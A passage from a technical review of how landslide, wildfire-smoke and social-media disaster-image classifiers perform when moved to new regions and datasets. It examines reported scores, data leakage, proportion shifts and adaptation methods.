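|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| China | 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.49 |
| Japan | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| All three | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

Models transferred poorly between Taiwan and Japan in both directions, but their errors differed. The ResU-Net trained in Taiwan found only 19% of the landslide area in Japan, although 76% of what it flagged was correct. Of the models trained in Japan and tested in Taiwan, ResU-Net found 25% of the landslide area and 42% of what it flagged was correct, while U-Net found 81% but only 22% of what it flagged was correct. Their F1 scores were nearly equal (0.31 and 0.34), even though ResU-Net missed most of the landslide area and U-Net produced mostly false alarms.

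The networks trained in Japan scored higher when tested in China than when tested in Japan. Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues suspect this is because the Japanese landslides are varied and include many that resemble the Chinese ones. The Chinese test area contains only about one square kilometre of landslides, so the 0.004 lead of the ResU-Net trained in Japan over the one trained in China is weak evidence that it is better.

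The age of the landslides may explain part of the difficulty with Taiwan. The Chinese and Japanese images date from 11 months after the earthquakes, but the Taiwanese image dates from 2016, almost seven years after the typhoon. The Taiwanese outlines come from pictures taken between 2011 and 2013, so plants may have covered some labelled scars by the time of the image. Only a network trained in Taiwan could learn to allow for this, because the scars in the other regions were fresher. The matrix therefore combines the effects of region, trigger, landslide size and age.

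ResU-Net trained on all three areas matched local training in Taiwan but did worse than local training in China and Japan, although the researchers had expected the combined data to give the best general model. Most of the training images came from Taiwan, so the mixture may have favoured that area.

They conclude that ResU-Net performs better locally and U-Net transfers better. Averaged over three patch sizes and the six moves between countries, U-Net's F1 was 0.52 and ResU-Net's was 0.49. On local tests, U-Net averaged 0.65 and ResU-Net 0.68. These results are consistent with their conclusion, but the differences between the models are small compared with the drop in F1 caused by moving to another country.

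### Landslide4Sense and its two test sets

Landslide4Sense, a common benchmark, has two test sets that measure different things. The 2022 benchmark paper uses 3,799 image squares from Iburi in Japan, Kodagu in India, Rasuwa in Nepal and Taitung in Taiwan. Each covers 1.28 by 1.28 kilometres and has 14 layers: 12 Sentinel-2 bands, elevation and slope.

Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues trained 11 networks on the first quarter of the squares in each of four regions and tested them on the rest. F1 ranged from 0.56 for PSPNet to 0.72 for ResU-Net, with U-Net at 0.70. Using the first quarter instead of a random quarter leaves fewer test squares right beside training ones. But all four regions appear in both sets, so this is an in-distribution test, and the paper says that it does not evaluate transfer.

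The scores compare how well the networks detect landslides on new slopes within these four regions, so they don't indicate how many landslides a network would find in a fifth region. Most of the four regions are thickly vegetated, and the researchers warn that transfer to barer regions remains a big challenge.

Pooling the regions also hides a large shift in the proportion of land that landslides cover. In the training quarter, they cover about 5.5% of Iburi but only 0.01% of Kodagu. Across the whole collection they cover about 2%, so ResU-Net's recall of 0.68 and precision of 0.76 imply a false-positive rate of about 0.43%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 0.90 where landslides cover 5.5% of the ground and 0.24 where they cover 0.2%. F1 would drop from 0.77 to 0.35 between those two areas, even if the landslides and their surroundings looked the same.

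*The Outcome of the 2022 Landslide4Sense Competition* (Ghorbanzadeh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the second test set. The competition's organisers used all 3,799 squares for training and took 245 validation squares and 800 test squares from other places, which makes this a held-out-region test. They trained a U-Net on about four times as many squares as the U-Net in the earlier test, but its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for the earlier one.

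| U-Net | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four regions | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Other regions | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The loss is entirely in precision. Either more look-alikes or a smaller share of landslides in the new regions would lower it. The organisers released labels only for the training squares, so competitors couldn't tell these two causes apart.

The winning team reached an F1 of 0.745 by using the unlabelled test images. The mean and standard deviation of brightness in each band differed clearly between the training and test sets, so the team rescaled each set with its own values. On the validation set, this helped more than any other single step. The method resembles AdaBN, but it acts on the images before they enter the network. In the flood tests by Kolluru and colleagues, rescaling each scene by its own averages lowered accuracy. Averages over hundreds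 of squares are probably safer, because no single flood or landslide can shift them much.

The team then added several rounds of self-training on the test images, which raised F1 from 0.731 to 0.745. The second-placed team also tried self-training. Its F1 rose from 0.739 to 0.761 when it used all of the model's labels, but fell to 0.727 when it used only the most confident half.

The winner scored higher than the best network in the earlier test, which scored 0.72, but also combined three larger networks, trained them on more data and adapted them to the test images. New regions may therefore still be harder, despite the higher score. The competition also gives a single score for all its test regions, so a network could fail completely in one and still rank well.

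### Why slope may transfer when colour does not

Gravity pulls a block of soil along a slope with a force of W · sin(θ), where W is the block's weight and θ is the angle of the slope. This force is 9% of the weight at 5 degrees and 57% at 35 degrees. The relation does not depend on country, season or sunlight. A gravel riverbed and a fresh landslide scar may have the same colour in a satellite image, but the riverbed is almost level, so slope data can help a classifier tell them apart.

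Slope is better at ruling out landslides than at finding them, since most steep ground doesn't slide in any one event. When Liu and colleagues ranked places in 42 events by terrain alone, the AUC was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.71. Terrain therefore helps somewhat across regions, but not nearly enough to replace the image.

There are several cases in which slope would mislead a network:

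- Quarry faces, road cuttings and natural cliffs are bare and steep.
- Debris can run far out onto a flat valley floor, where a rule based on slope would delete it.
- A slope map with 30-metre cells blurs small landslides. An average slide in the Japanese test area, if square, is about three cells wide.
- The usual angle differs between regions. A network trained in a steep Chinese valley may reject slides on the lower hills of Hokkaido.

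Elevation is often included in the input alongside slope, but it is a riskier cue. In the Landslide4Sense data, landslides in Nepal usually lie at low elevations along rivers, while those in Kodagu lie at about the same height as the surrounding land. A network could also use elevation as a shortcut, identifying the region an image comes from and learning that region's usual share of landslides.

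Slope is a popular input, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. In the study of Taiwan, China and Japan, Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues write that slope often helped to separate landslides from bare land. But they give no scores without it, and the network they describe has four input channels, which matches the number of optical bands and leaves none for slope. In the second-placed competition team's tests, a U-Net scored 0.600 with seven optical bands and 0.611 with all 14 layers, which include slope and elevation but also five more optical bands. A transformer scored 0.656 with only red, green and blue and 0.558 with all 14 layers. Adding terrain together with more optical bands can therefore make a model worse.

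### GeoPhysAdapter on 55 events

In GeoPhysAdapter, Liu and colleagues keep terrain data separate from the image and use it only to correct a finished map. They tested the method on 7,890 image squares from four datasets, covering 55 landslide events around the world. They divided the events into four groups and held out one group at a time, so each event served once as an unfamiliar one.

The team started with a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, the foundation model from the flood tests. They froze its encoder and trained a new decoder to label landslides from Sentinel-2 images, two taken before the event and two after. On held-out events, the model had an IoU of 0.218, equivalent to an F1 of 0.36. It missed 59% of the landslide area, and 68% of the area it flagged was not landslide.

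Most false alarms were whole patches in the wrong place, with 70% of the falsely flagged area in patches that contained at most 10% real landslide. False patches tended to be smaller than correct ones (by area, the median was 207 metres across, compared with 392 metres). Deleting small patches would not solve the problem, however, because a minimum size of 200 pixels would remove 23% of the correct area along with 39% of the false area.

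#### Correcting single pixels

The first version adjusts the model's score for each pixel. The score is a number that equals 0 when the model gives a landslide a probability of 0.5:

new score = old score + q · α · b · tanh(r · m)

Here r is calculated from 17 terrain measures, such as slope and curvature, and is negative where they make a landslide less likely. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and b sets the largest possible change. The factor α allows larger changes where the image model's prediction is uncertain. If terrain data are missing, q is 0 and the old score does not change. Soil data determine m, which multiplies r by a factor of 0.75 to 1.25, and rainfall affects only α.

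For example, an old score of 0.4 means a probability of 0.60. If the pixel lies on a flat riverbank, a correction of −0.8 lowers the score to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the pixel is no longer labelled a landslide.

This version raised IoU from 0.218 to 0.225. Terrain cells are about 30 metres wide and image pixels are 10 metres wide, so the terrain data can't show exactly where a landslide ends. Soil cells are about 250 metres wide, and a rainfall cell is larger than the whole image square. Neither soil nor rainfall data reliably improved mapping.

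#### Removing whole patches

The second version groups adjacent flagged pixels into patches and keeps or deletes each patch as a whole. A separate program, trained only on other events, estimates how much of each patch is real landslide. It uses 92 measures of the patch's shape, terrain, position in the drainage network, change in colour and the image model's confidence.

The rule for deletion follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose a patch has i correct pixels and f false ones. Deleting it changes IoU from

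J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

to

(TP − i) / (TP + FP + FN − f)

The second value is higher if i / f is less than J, which means the patch's purity (its share of correct pixels) is below J / (1 + J). When J is 0.218, this limit is 0.179. The program deletes a 400-pixel patch with 60 correct pixels because its purity is only 0.15. It keeps a patch of the same size with 100 correct pixels because its purity is 0.25, even though three quarters of the patch is wrong.

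This rule raises IoU when the purity estimates are correct, but it may not suit a rescue team. Along with 340 false landslide pixels, it removes the 60 real ones, which might cover a road or a village.

Deleting patches raised IoU to 0.249. It removed 44% of the false area and 10% of the correctly mapped area, so precision rose from 0.32 to 0.43 while recall fell from 0.41 to 0.37. IoU is a better measure here than the number of wrong pixels, which Liu and colleagues emphasise and which fell by 24%. The number of wrong pixels is misleading because deleting every patch would reduce it by 32% but leave no landslides detected.

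#### How much of the gain comes from terrain

The team checked that the program used the terrain data by giving it misplaced terrain data and leaving everything else unchanged. They also repeated the test with all settings fixed in advance, using 26 events for fitting and 29 for testing.

| Terrain data | Gain in IoU, all events | Gain in IoU, 29 events |
|---|---|---|
| Correct place | 0.031 | 0.027 |
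| Shifted by 320 metres | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Shifted by 640 metres | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Taken from another event | 0.008 | 0.014 |

Correct terrain data gave the best results in both tests, which is good evidence that terrain matters. But terrain data from another event still gave a quarter of the gain in the first test and half in the second, so that part must come from other clues, such as the size and shape of the patches. The benefit of exact position is also uncertain. Shifting the terrain data by 320 metres lowered the score by 0.016 in the first test and by only 0.006 in the second, perhaps because hillsides often continue for hundreds of metres.

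The team also ran the program using only colour changes and the model's confidence, which raised IoU by 0.004. Adding terrain raised it by 0.023. This comparison is biased towards terrain because the terrain measures also include each patch's area and outline. The misplaced-terrain test avoids this bias because the patches keep their shapes.

The method also raised the IoU of four other image models by 0.018 to 0.024. All four had started below 0.12, so their maps remained poor.

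#### The errors that remain

GeoPhysAdapter can remove false landslides from a map but can't add missed ones, and the corrected map still lacks 63% of the landslide area. The team considered adding nearby patches that the image model had rejected. Choosing perfectly among them would have raised IoU by 0.056, but the program ranked these patches too poorly for the ranking to be useful.

The gains are also uneven across events. The pooled IoU gives most weight to events with large mapped areas. When each of the 29 events counts equally, IoU changes by an average of −0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.009). An agency facing one new event therefore has little reason to expect a higher IoU, although it can expect fewer wrong pixels.

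When the team held out a whole dataset, the gain fell to almost nothing (0.0006). All the images come from Sentinel-2, so a change of sensor is an unlikely cause. The datasets cover different events, and their annotators drew the outlines differently. If one dataset's outlines include the debris at the foot of a slope and another's include only the scar, the same patch has a different purity in each. Terrain data can't correct for this difference in how landslides are labelled.

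### Season, place and date

None of these studies isolates the effect of season. In the study of Taiwan, China and Japan, every image dates from July or August, so transfer was poor even without a large difference in calendar month. In the Landslide4Sense competition, the winning team attributes the difference in brightness between the training and test sets to both place and time, but the test does not separate their effects.

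To avoid cloud, Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues also had to use images in Landslide4Sense from dates well away from some events. The first Sentinel-2 satellite went into orbit in June 2015, two months after the Nepal earthquake and almost six years after the typhoon in Taiwan. A difference between two of these regions can therefore reflect the season, the age of the landslide scars or the place itself.

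A direct test would use images of the same landslides from different months, with the same labels. Suppose a network has an F1 of 0.70 in the first summer after an event, 0.45 in the following winter and 0.66 in the next summer. The drop of 0.04 between summers suggests that plants growing back had lowered F1 by about 0.02 by midwinter. The other 0.23 or so of the winter drop would then come from leaf fall, snow, low sunlight and other seasonal changes. Comparing winters with and without snow could separate some of these effects.

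Images from before the event help distinguish new landslides from roads and quarries, which appear in both images, but seasonal changes can still cause errors. If the trees have leaves in the earlier image but not in the later one, a whole forest appears to lose its vegetation at once. GeoPhysAdapter uses the closest usable dates before and after each event, which limits this effect unless cloud cover leaves a gap of several months. An image from the same month a year earlier would match the leaves better, but any roads, fields or landslides that appeared during that year would also show up as changes.

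## Fire and smoke cameras moved to new landscapes

A hilltop camera photographs the same valley all day, and a classifier has to distinguish the first thin smoke from fog, low cloud, dust and haze. Early smoke resembles all of these because it is pale, semi-transparent and has no sharp outline. Almost no frames contain smoke, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Both the smoke and the things that look like it change in a new landscape.

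### How false alarms add up over a day

The public camera network ALERTWildfire covers much of the western United States with about 130 cameras, each supplying one image a minute. Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) collected training images from this network for *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*. They also cite a Portuguese system that detected 80.4% of smoke images with a false-positive rate of 1.13%.

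In 12 hours of daylight, a camera takes 720 usable frames. At the Portuguese rate, about eight would raise a false alarm each day, or more than 1,000 across 130 cameras. Suppose one fire a month comes into each camera's view, with smoke visible for 40 minutes. Of the month's 21,600 daylight frames, the system correctly flags 32 and wrongly flags about 244, so its precision is 0.12. On a test set with equal numbers of smoke and clear images, the same system would have a precision of 0.99.

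Requiring two flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms much less than it would if errors were independent, because a cloud that triggers a false alarm at 10:00 is usually still there at 10:01. With independent errors, the requirement would cut false alarms from eight a day to about one every 11 days.

### FIgLib and SmokeyNet

*FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) released the Fire Ignition Library (FIgLib), which became a main source of smoke images. It holds 24,800 images from 101 mountaintop cameras in HPWREN, a research network in Southern California. Each of its 315 sequences runs from about 40 minutes before a fire starts to 40 minutes after, at one frame a minute.

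SmokeyNet, the network they trained on it, divides each image into 45 overlapping tiles. A CNN extracts features from every tile in the current frame and the previous one. A recurrent network combines the two frames to capture the smoke's movement, and a transformer turns the results for all the tiles into one score for the image. On 62 held-out sequences, SmokeyNet had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.83. It took an average of 3.1 minutes to detect a fire.

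These scores imply a false-positive rate of about 9%, or about 65 false alarms per camera in 12 hours of daylight. Low cloud was a common cause of false alarms. The rate in ordinary weather could differ, since all the clear frames in FIgLib come from the minutes before a fire. A plain ResNet-50 detected fires after one minute on average, but it flagged more than half of the clear frames.

Three lab members who each looked at one image from each test sequence had a precision of 0.94, and Dewangan and colleagues conclude that people raise fewer false alarms than SmokeyNet. But the published scores imply that about 70% of the images shown to people contained smoke, compared with 51% in SmokeyNet's test. If 70% of SmokeyNet's test images had contained smoke, its precision would have been about 0.95.

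The team split the data by sequence, so no frame of a test sequence appeared in training. However, all the sequences come from one camera network in Southern California, so the result measures performance on new fires in that region. A test sequence can show a hillside that also appears in the training data, recorded during an earlier fire. The file names also indicate that two of the test sequences show the same fire from different cameras. One processing step depends on these cameras too, because the program cuts off the top 352 rows of each image to remove cloud, which is safe only where the horizon lies well below that line.

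Later work did not test SmokeyNet on fires outside Southern California. *Multimodal Wildland Fire Smoke Detection* (Baldota, Ramaprasad and colleagues, 2022) added measurements from weather sensors, but the camera images still came from Southern California, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2023). Sage Continuum's *Wildfire Classifier* compares SmokeyNet with simpler networks on San Diego fires and cloud images from Singapore. The Singapore images can reveal new false alarms, but they can't show whether a network detects smoke in front of a forest in a new region.

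### Smoke from other countries

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke*, point out that the largest earlier set of real images with outlined smoke came entirely from the United States, mainly from FIgLib. They collected 15,248 images in Australia, many of them from planned burns, where they could start filming before ignition. They combined these with images from the United States, Finland, Thailand, Brazil, Croatia, China and Vietnam, for a total of 70,818.

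In their tests on datasets left out of training, a geographically mixed training set gave better results than a single dataset for the same training effort. This agrees with the earthquake damage tests in which adding a second country helped. The Australian images are of little use for measuring false alarms, though, because the team kept only frames from periods of active burning.

Lostanlen and colleagues built a collection from France, Spain and the United States, and kept each fire in only one of the training, validation and test sets. In their cross-dataset tests, a small detection network had an F1 of around 0.6 on this collection. Part of the difficulty is that the smoke is small. The box around a plume covers on average 1% of the image in their single-image set, compared with 14% in SmokeFrames, an older set with many zoomed-in views. For a network trained on SmokeFrames, the smoke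 would therefore look different from the training images even on the same hillside. The new collection may still be easier than real use, because an earlier smoke detector selected most of the candidate images, and fires it missed had little chance of entering the test set.

*AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on camera frames from 17 fires between January and September 2026. The models detected smoke in 51% to 64% of the frames that showed it. When they were also given a reference frame from the same camera sequence, they detected it in 55% to 74%, but four of the six raised more false alarms. The other two raised none on 84 clear frames. A sample of 84 is too small to show that a model is usable, because a model with a true false-positive rate of 3.5%, or 25 false alarms per camera per day, could still raise none.

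### Training on one fire dataset and testing on another

The broadest cross-dataset test uses photographs of fires instead of minute-by-minute camera frames. In *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years*, Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of 11 datasets and tested each model on all 11. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the datasets.

| Training data | DeepFire | FF-Det | Kaggle | FIRE | D-Fire | FiSmo |
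|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFire | 96.5 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 40.9 | 4.1 |
| FF-Det | 45.5 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 3.0 |
| Kaggle | 48.4 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 41.1 | 5.5 |
| FIRE | 91.2 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 92.3 | 63.0 | 91.4 |
| D-Fire | 59.5 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| FiSmo | 17.8 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 38.9 | 94.4 |

The network trained on DeepFire did as well on Kaggle as on DeepFire. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues attribute this to the useful features and variety of such datasets. Another possibility is that the datasets share pictures. DeepFire, Kaggle and FF-Det each contain exactly 1,900 images, half with fire and half without, and all three come from search engines. Different searches for "forest fire" are likely to return many of the same photographs, and a network can recognise a test picture it was trained on.

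Shared images can't explain all of the results, because the network trained on Kaggle scored only 48.4% on DeepFire. If the two sets were mostly the same, transfer should work in both directions. Removing near-duplicate photographs and scoring the networks again could settle the question, but the review does not discuss overlap. Until then, the scores around 96% are weak evidence of transfer to new fires.

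The low values are hard to interpret too. In the FiSmo column, precision is mostly 100% and accuracy about equals recall, which suggests that all the test images show fire. A model that labelled every image "fire" would then score 100%, so the 90.1% for D-Fire doesn't prove good transfer. The 4.1% for DeepFire means the network missed almost every fire. The same cell lists 40% recall and 90% F1, which contradict the accuracy, but Kaggle and FF-Det gave similarly low accuracies.

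Differences between the datasets probably contribute to the low accuracy. DeepFire shows rural wildfires, while FiSmo also includes cities and has separate labels for smoke. But unfamiliar images alone would normally push a two-class model's accuracy towards 50% on a balanced set, the score expected from guessing. The network trained on FiSmo scored 15.0% on Kaggle, which is what a network with 85% accuracy would score if the codes for "fire" and "no fire" were swapped in one dataset. Such a mistake would fit the results of training on FiSmo and testing on the three search-engine sets, and of the reverse, but not the 91.4% that the network trained on FIRE scored on FiSmo.

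The review also tested networks that draw boxes around fire and smoke. The network with the largest training set, the 21,527 images of D-Fire, transferred less well than one trained on 738 aerial images from FLAME3. On datasets other than their own, the D-Fire network had an F1 of 0.12 to 0.26 across four sets, and the FLAME3 network scored 0.41 to 0.79.

### GWFP and an outside test

*A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (Hamdan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Global Wildfire Prevention Dataset (GWFP). Its sources include HPWREN and Bilkent University in Turkey. For the main test, the team cut images and video frames into small patches, which gave 26,000 with smoke, 618 with flames and 27,200 with neither. They split the data before cutting the patches, so overlapping patches from one frame could not fall on both sides of the split.

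One study trained on GWFP and tested on FlameVision, a separate dataset. It ruled out other datasets, such as MIVIA, because they also contain HPWREN images.

| Network | Accuracy, GWFP | Accuracy, FlameVision | F1, GWFP | F1, FlameVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 94.6% | 82.1% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18 | 95.0% | 82.3% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.7% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
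| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| HTE-ResNet50 | 95.2% | 91.9% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

HTE-ResNet50, the team's own network, adds to each block of layers a mathematical transform that mixes values from across the activation map using only additions and subtractions. It had the best accuracy on both collections, but the F1 score of the smaller MobileNetV2 dropped slightly less on the new one. As with xBD, the networks' scores on familiar data hardly predicted their ranking on new data. Of these five networks, ResNet18 ranked second on GWFP and fourth on FlameVision.

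Part of the drop in F1 probably comes from a proportion shift. The paper describes FlameVision as 58% smoke images, but ResNet18 could not have an accuracy of 82.3% and an F1 of only 0.63 with that share. The scores fit a test set in which roughly 30% of the images show fire, compared with 49% in GWFP. The appearance shift must still contribute, because ResNet18 would have found only about half of the fires in such a set.

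For fog and fog-like cloud, the team used a two-stage system that first looks for movement. Its false-alarm rate was 0.40%, which would still mean about three false alarms per camera per day if the rate applies to single frames.

### From wildfires to peat fires

Peat burns underground, producing low, persistent smoke and weak or no flames. In *Toward Generalizable Deep Learning Based Peatland Fire Detection via Walsh–Hadamard Transform*, Hamdan, Tharima and colleagues (2026) adapted networks pretrained on GWFP to Malaysian peatland by fine-tuning them on labelled video. They had only ten videos, five with fire and five without. In each of five rounds, they trained on seven videos and tested on the other three.

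Pretraining helped every network. It raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on peat fires from 71.4% to 88.9%, and that of the team's modified version from 77.2% to 91.6%. The team also compared ways of training the modified version:

| Training | Accuracy, wildfire | Accuracy, peat fire |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire images only | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Then fine-tuned on peat fires | 69.0% | 91.6% |
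| Then fine-tuned on both | 89.7% | 90.1% |

Fine-tuning on peat fires alone made the network lose much of its ability to recognise wildfires, because training no longer penalised errors on them. Mixing in wildfire images prevented most of this loss but lowered the score on peat fires by 1.5 percentage points. A fire service whose cameras overlook both forest and peatland would do better with the network trained on both.

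#### Why the split must follow the videos

The longest peatland video has 1,620 frames. If a tester shuffled its frames and put 80% in the training set, about 96% of the test frames would have a direct neighbour in training (1 − 0.2²). Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network could score well by memorising the training frames. The problem is worse in this dataset because every video shows fire either in all of its frames or in none, so the network could predict the label just by recognising the place, without detecting smoke.

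An earlier team that trained a detector on FIgLib had done something similar. According to Dewangan and colleagues, its test images came from the same sequences as its training images, only ten minutes apart. The team reported an F1 of 0.89, higher than SmokeyNet's. When it ran the detector on 65 cameras for nine days, only 21% of the notifications showed smoke from a real fire, even after it merged repeated alarms within an hour. Because fires are rare, precision would be lower in any field trial, so the overlap between training and test images explains only part of the difference.

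The split by video makes the peatland scores more credible, but they remain uncertain. The team chose the best version of each network on the same three videos that it used for scoring, which favours versions that happened to do well on those videos. It also reports that the modified network detected the fire in all five videos that contained one, but a system that detects only 55% of fires would still detect all five about one time in 20. On the fire-free videos, between 0.2% and 8.8% of each video's frames had a false alarm, and about 2.4% did overall (17 of 720). Cloud and fog caused many of the errors.

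### Training on synthetic smoke

Outlining real smoke by hand is slow, but a program that pastes smoke into a picture already has the outline. In *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection*, Gaba (2025) pasted smoke onto clear camera images from California and tried two methods of adapting segmentation networks from these labelled images to unlabelled real ones. Both methods use adversarial training, one of the families of domain adaptation described for the Los Angeles fires, but apply it to the network's output maps.

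In AdaptSegNet, the discriminator has to tell the predicted smoke maps of synthetic images from those of real ones. AdvEnt uses maps of uncertainty instead. For a pixel with smoke probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If a network gives a pixel probability p of being smoke, the entropy of that prediction is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Networks trained on synthetic smoke tend to be confident on synthetic images and unsure on real ones, so AdvEnt trains them to be equally confident on both. This can also make them more confident in wrong predictions. For example, if p for a faint plume falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the entropy falls too, but the network still misses the plume.

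Gaba labelled 400 real smoke images to score two adaptation methods, AdaptSegNet and AdvEnt, which reached a mean IoU of 0.07 and 0.04. A U-Net trained first on synthetic images and then on 80% of the labelled real ones reached 0.19 on the remaining 20%. Real labels helped more than either adaptation method, although the networks differ and even the best result is poor. Gaba reports no score for the same networks without adaptation, so the two methods may have helped a little or made the results worse (negative transfer).

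Gaba suspects that the pasted smoke stands out too clearly. The usual formula for blending smoke into a picture explains why this matters:

pixel = α · smoke + (1 − α) · background

Where smoke of brightness 200 covers a hillside of brightness 80, the pixel has a brightness of 104 if the smoke's opacity, α, is 0.2, and 176 if α is 0.8. The pixel is therefore 24 brighter than the bare hillside for the thin smoke and 96 brighter for the thick smoke. A network trained on thick smoke can find a plume's dense core but miss its edges, or miss a young plume altogether.

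Three methods for generating more realistic images failed. Style transfer, which copies the texture of real smoke onto the pasted plume, left sharp edges and the wrong colours. Pix2Pix, which generates an image from a smoke outline, produced hazy pictures with artefacts. CycleGAN, which translates between two unpaired sets of images, also added artefacts and blurred the scene.

Image matting looked better. It estimates the opacity (α) of every pixel in a real plume, so the plume keeps its soft edges on a new background. But someone first has to mark by hand which areas are certainly smoke and which are doubtful. Gaba did not have time to do this for enough images to train a network, so the improvement is only a visual impression.

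Li and colleagues cite a comparison that also supports including real images. Networks trained on 1,000 real and 4,000 synthetic images did better than networks trained only on more than 70,000 synthetic ones.

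## Photographs from social media in a new disaster

A hilltop fire camera stays in one place, but a posted photograph can be taken from any height and distance with any phone, and it can show a whole flooded valley or a single cracked wall. People also mostly photograph and post what strikes them, whereas a satellite image includes the intact houses in its frame. A hundred pictures may show the same collapsed bridge, and a street without pictures may be undamaged or cut off.

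Relief agencies still want these pictures because they can contain information that official surveys miss. *Identifying Disaster Damage Images Using a Domain Adaptation Approach* (Li, Caragea and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of Hurricane Harvey that found the US emergency agency FEMA missed 46% of the critical damage information people posted on Twitter.

### What a classifier has to decide

Alam, Ofli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification*, divide the work into four tasks:

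- disaster type: earthquake, fire, flood, hurricane, landslide, other disaster or no disaster
- informativeness: useful for humanitarian aid or not
- humanitarian category: affected people, damaged infrastructure, rescue and donations, or none of these
- damage severity: severe, mild, or little to none

Alam and colleagues combined five image collections from Twitter, Instagram and search engines into a benchmark with between 16,769 and 59,717 labelled images per task. One of their main sources is CrisisMMD, which contains 18,082 images from tweets about seven disasters in 2017, along with the text of the tweets.

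The choice of source alone can cause a proportion shift, because the share of informative images depends heavily on how a collection was made. The share is 9% in one Twitter collection and 70% in another collection that includes Google results for phrases such as "damage building". A filter that finds 85% of informative images and wrongly passes 15% of the others would have a precision of about 0.35 on the first and 0.93 on the second.

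### Copies in the training and test sets

People repost, crop and resize popular photographs. If a tester shuffles the images and puts 70% in the training set, a test photograph with one other copy in the dataset has a 70% chance of having that copy in training. With four other copies, the chance that at least one is in training is 99%. The network can then classify the test photograph by matching it to a training copy, without using the visible damage.

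To remove this overlap, Alam and colleagues used a CNN to turn every image into a list of features. For each test image, they looked up the training image with the most similar features and compared the two by eye. They found 5,593 exact or near duplicates across the test sets and moved them into the training sets. They kept these images because they were already labelled and because slightly altered copies can help training.

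The sizes of the final test sets suggest that copies were common. The largest collection for damage severity has 25,820 images, and a 20% test set would contain 5,164. The final test set had only 3,492, so about a third of the images probably had a copy in training or validation. Among images of severe damage, about 40% were lost, assuming the original split had the same proportion of each damage level as the full collection.

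If a classifier is right on 75% of new photographs and 98% of copies of training photographs, and a third of the test images are copies, its measured accuracy is about 83%. Alam and colleagues give no scores with the duplicates left in, so the real inflation is unknown.

Duplicate images can also distort comparisons between training sets. Nguyen, Alam and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing*, trained a severity classifier with and without duplicates and irrelevant images. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the images in turn after training on the rest. With duplicates left in, many test images would have a copy in the training set, so a higher score on the unfiltered images would not prove that they make better training data.

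Even with copies removed, the benchmark's training and test sets contain photographs from the same disasters, so it doesn't test how well a classifier works in a new one. For example, two people's photographs of the same bridge can look different enough to count as separate images, and one could end up in each set.

### Training on one collection and testing on all

Alam and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on single collections and on all of them together, then scored every version on the combined test set. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, with each class weighted by its number of images.

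| Training collection | Informativeness | Damage severity |
|---|---|---|
| Damage Assessment Dataset (Twitter, Google) | 0.797 | 0.709 |
| CrisisMMD (Twitter) | 0.790 | 0.374 |
| Damage Multimodal Dataset, or DMD (Instagram, Google) | 0.799 | 0.663 |
| All collections for the task | 0.851 | 0.736 |

The number of training images explains little of the difference in scores between classifiers trained on single collections. For informativeness, a classifier trained on DMD scores the same as one trained on the Damage Assessment Dataset, which has five times as many training images. CrisisMMD's low score for severity is probably due largely to proportion shift. Of its training images, 65% show severe damage and 13% show little or none, compared with 28% and 55% in the combined test set.

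The combined test set includes images from each training collection, so these scores probably overstate how well a model would do on a collection it was not trained on. The choice of network mattered less than the training data. When trained on all the data, nine of the ten networks had an average F1 between 0.75 and 0.80 over the four tasks.

### Early tests on other disasters

Nguyen, Ofli and colleagues (2017), in *Damage assessment from social media imagery data during disasters*, fine-tuned a CNN to grade damage in photographs from four disasters. They report high accuracy within and across disasters, and conclude that the features adapt effectively. Dar, Rehman and colleagues (2024), in *A Social Context-aware Graph-based Multimodal Attentive Learning Framework for Disaster Content Classification*, cite F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.89 for this work, but do not separate the within-disaster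 results from the cross-disaster ones.

Two years later, Li and colleagues examined transfer more closely, using 19,102 photographs of the Nepal earthquake, 1,724 of the Ecuador earthquake, 833 of Typhoon Ruby and 331 of Hurricane Matthew. They merged mild and severe damage into one class because telling them apart is very subjective. They then trained VGG-19, a CNN, on one disaster and tested it on another, for all 12 pairings.

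For each combination, they compared a model trained only on source data with one trained by adversarial adaptation, the method described for the Los Angeles fires. The adapted model also received 80% of the target photographs without labels. They trained a third model on those same photographs with labels, and tested all three on the remaining 20%.

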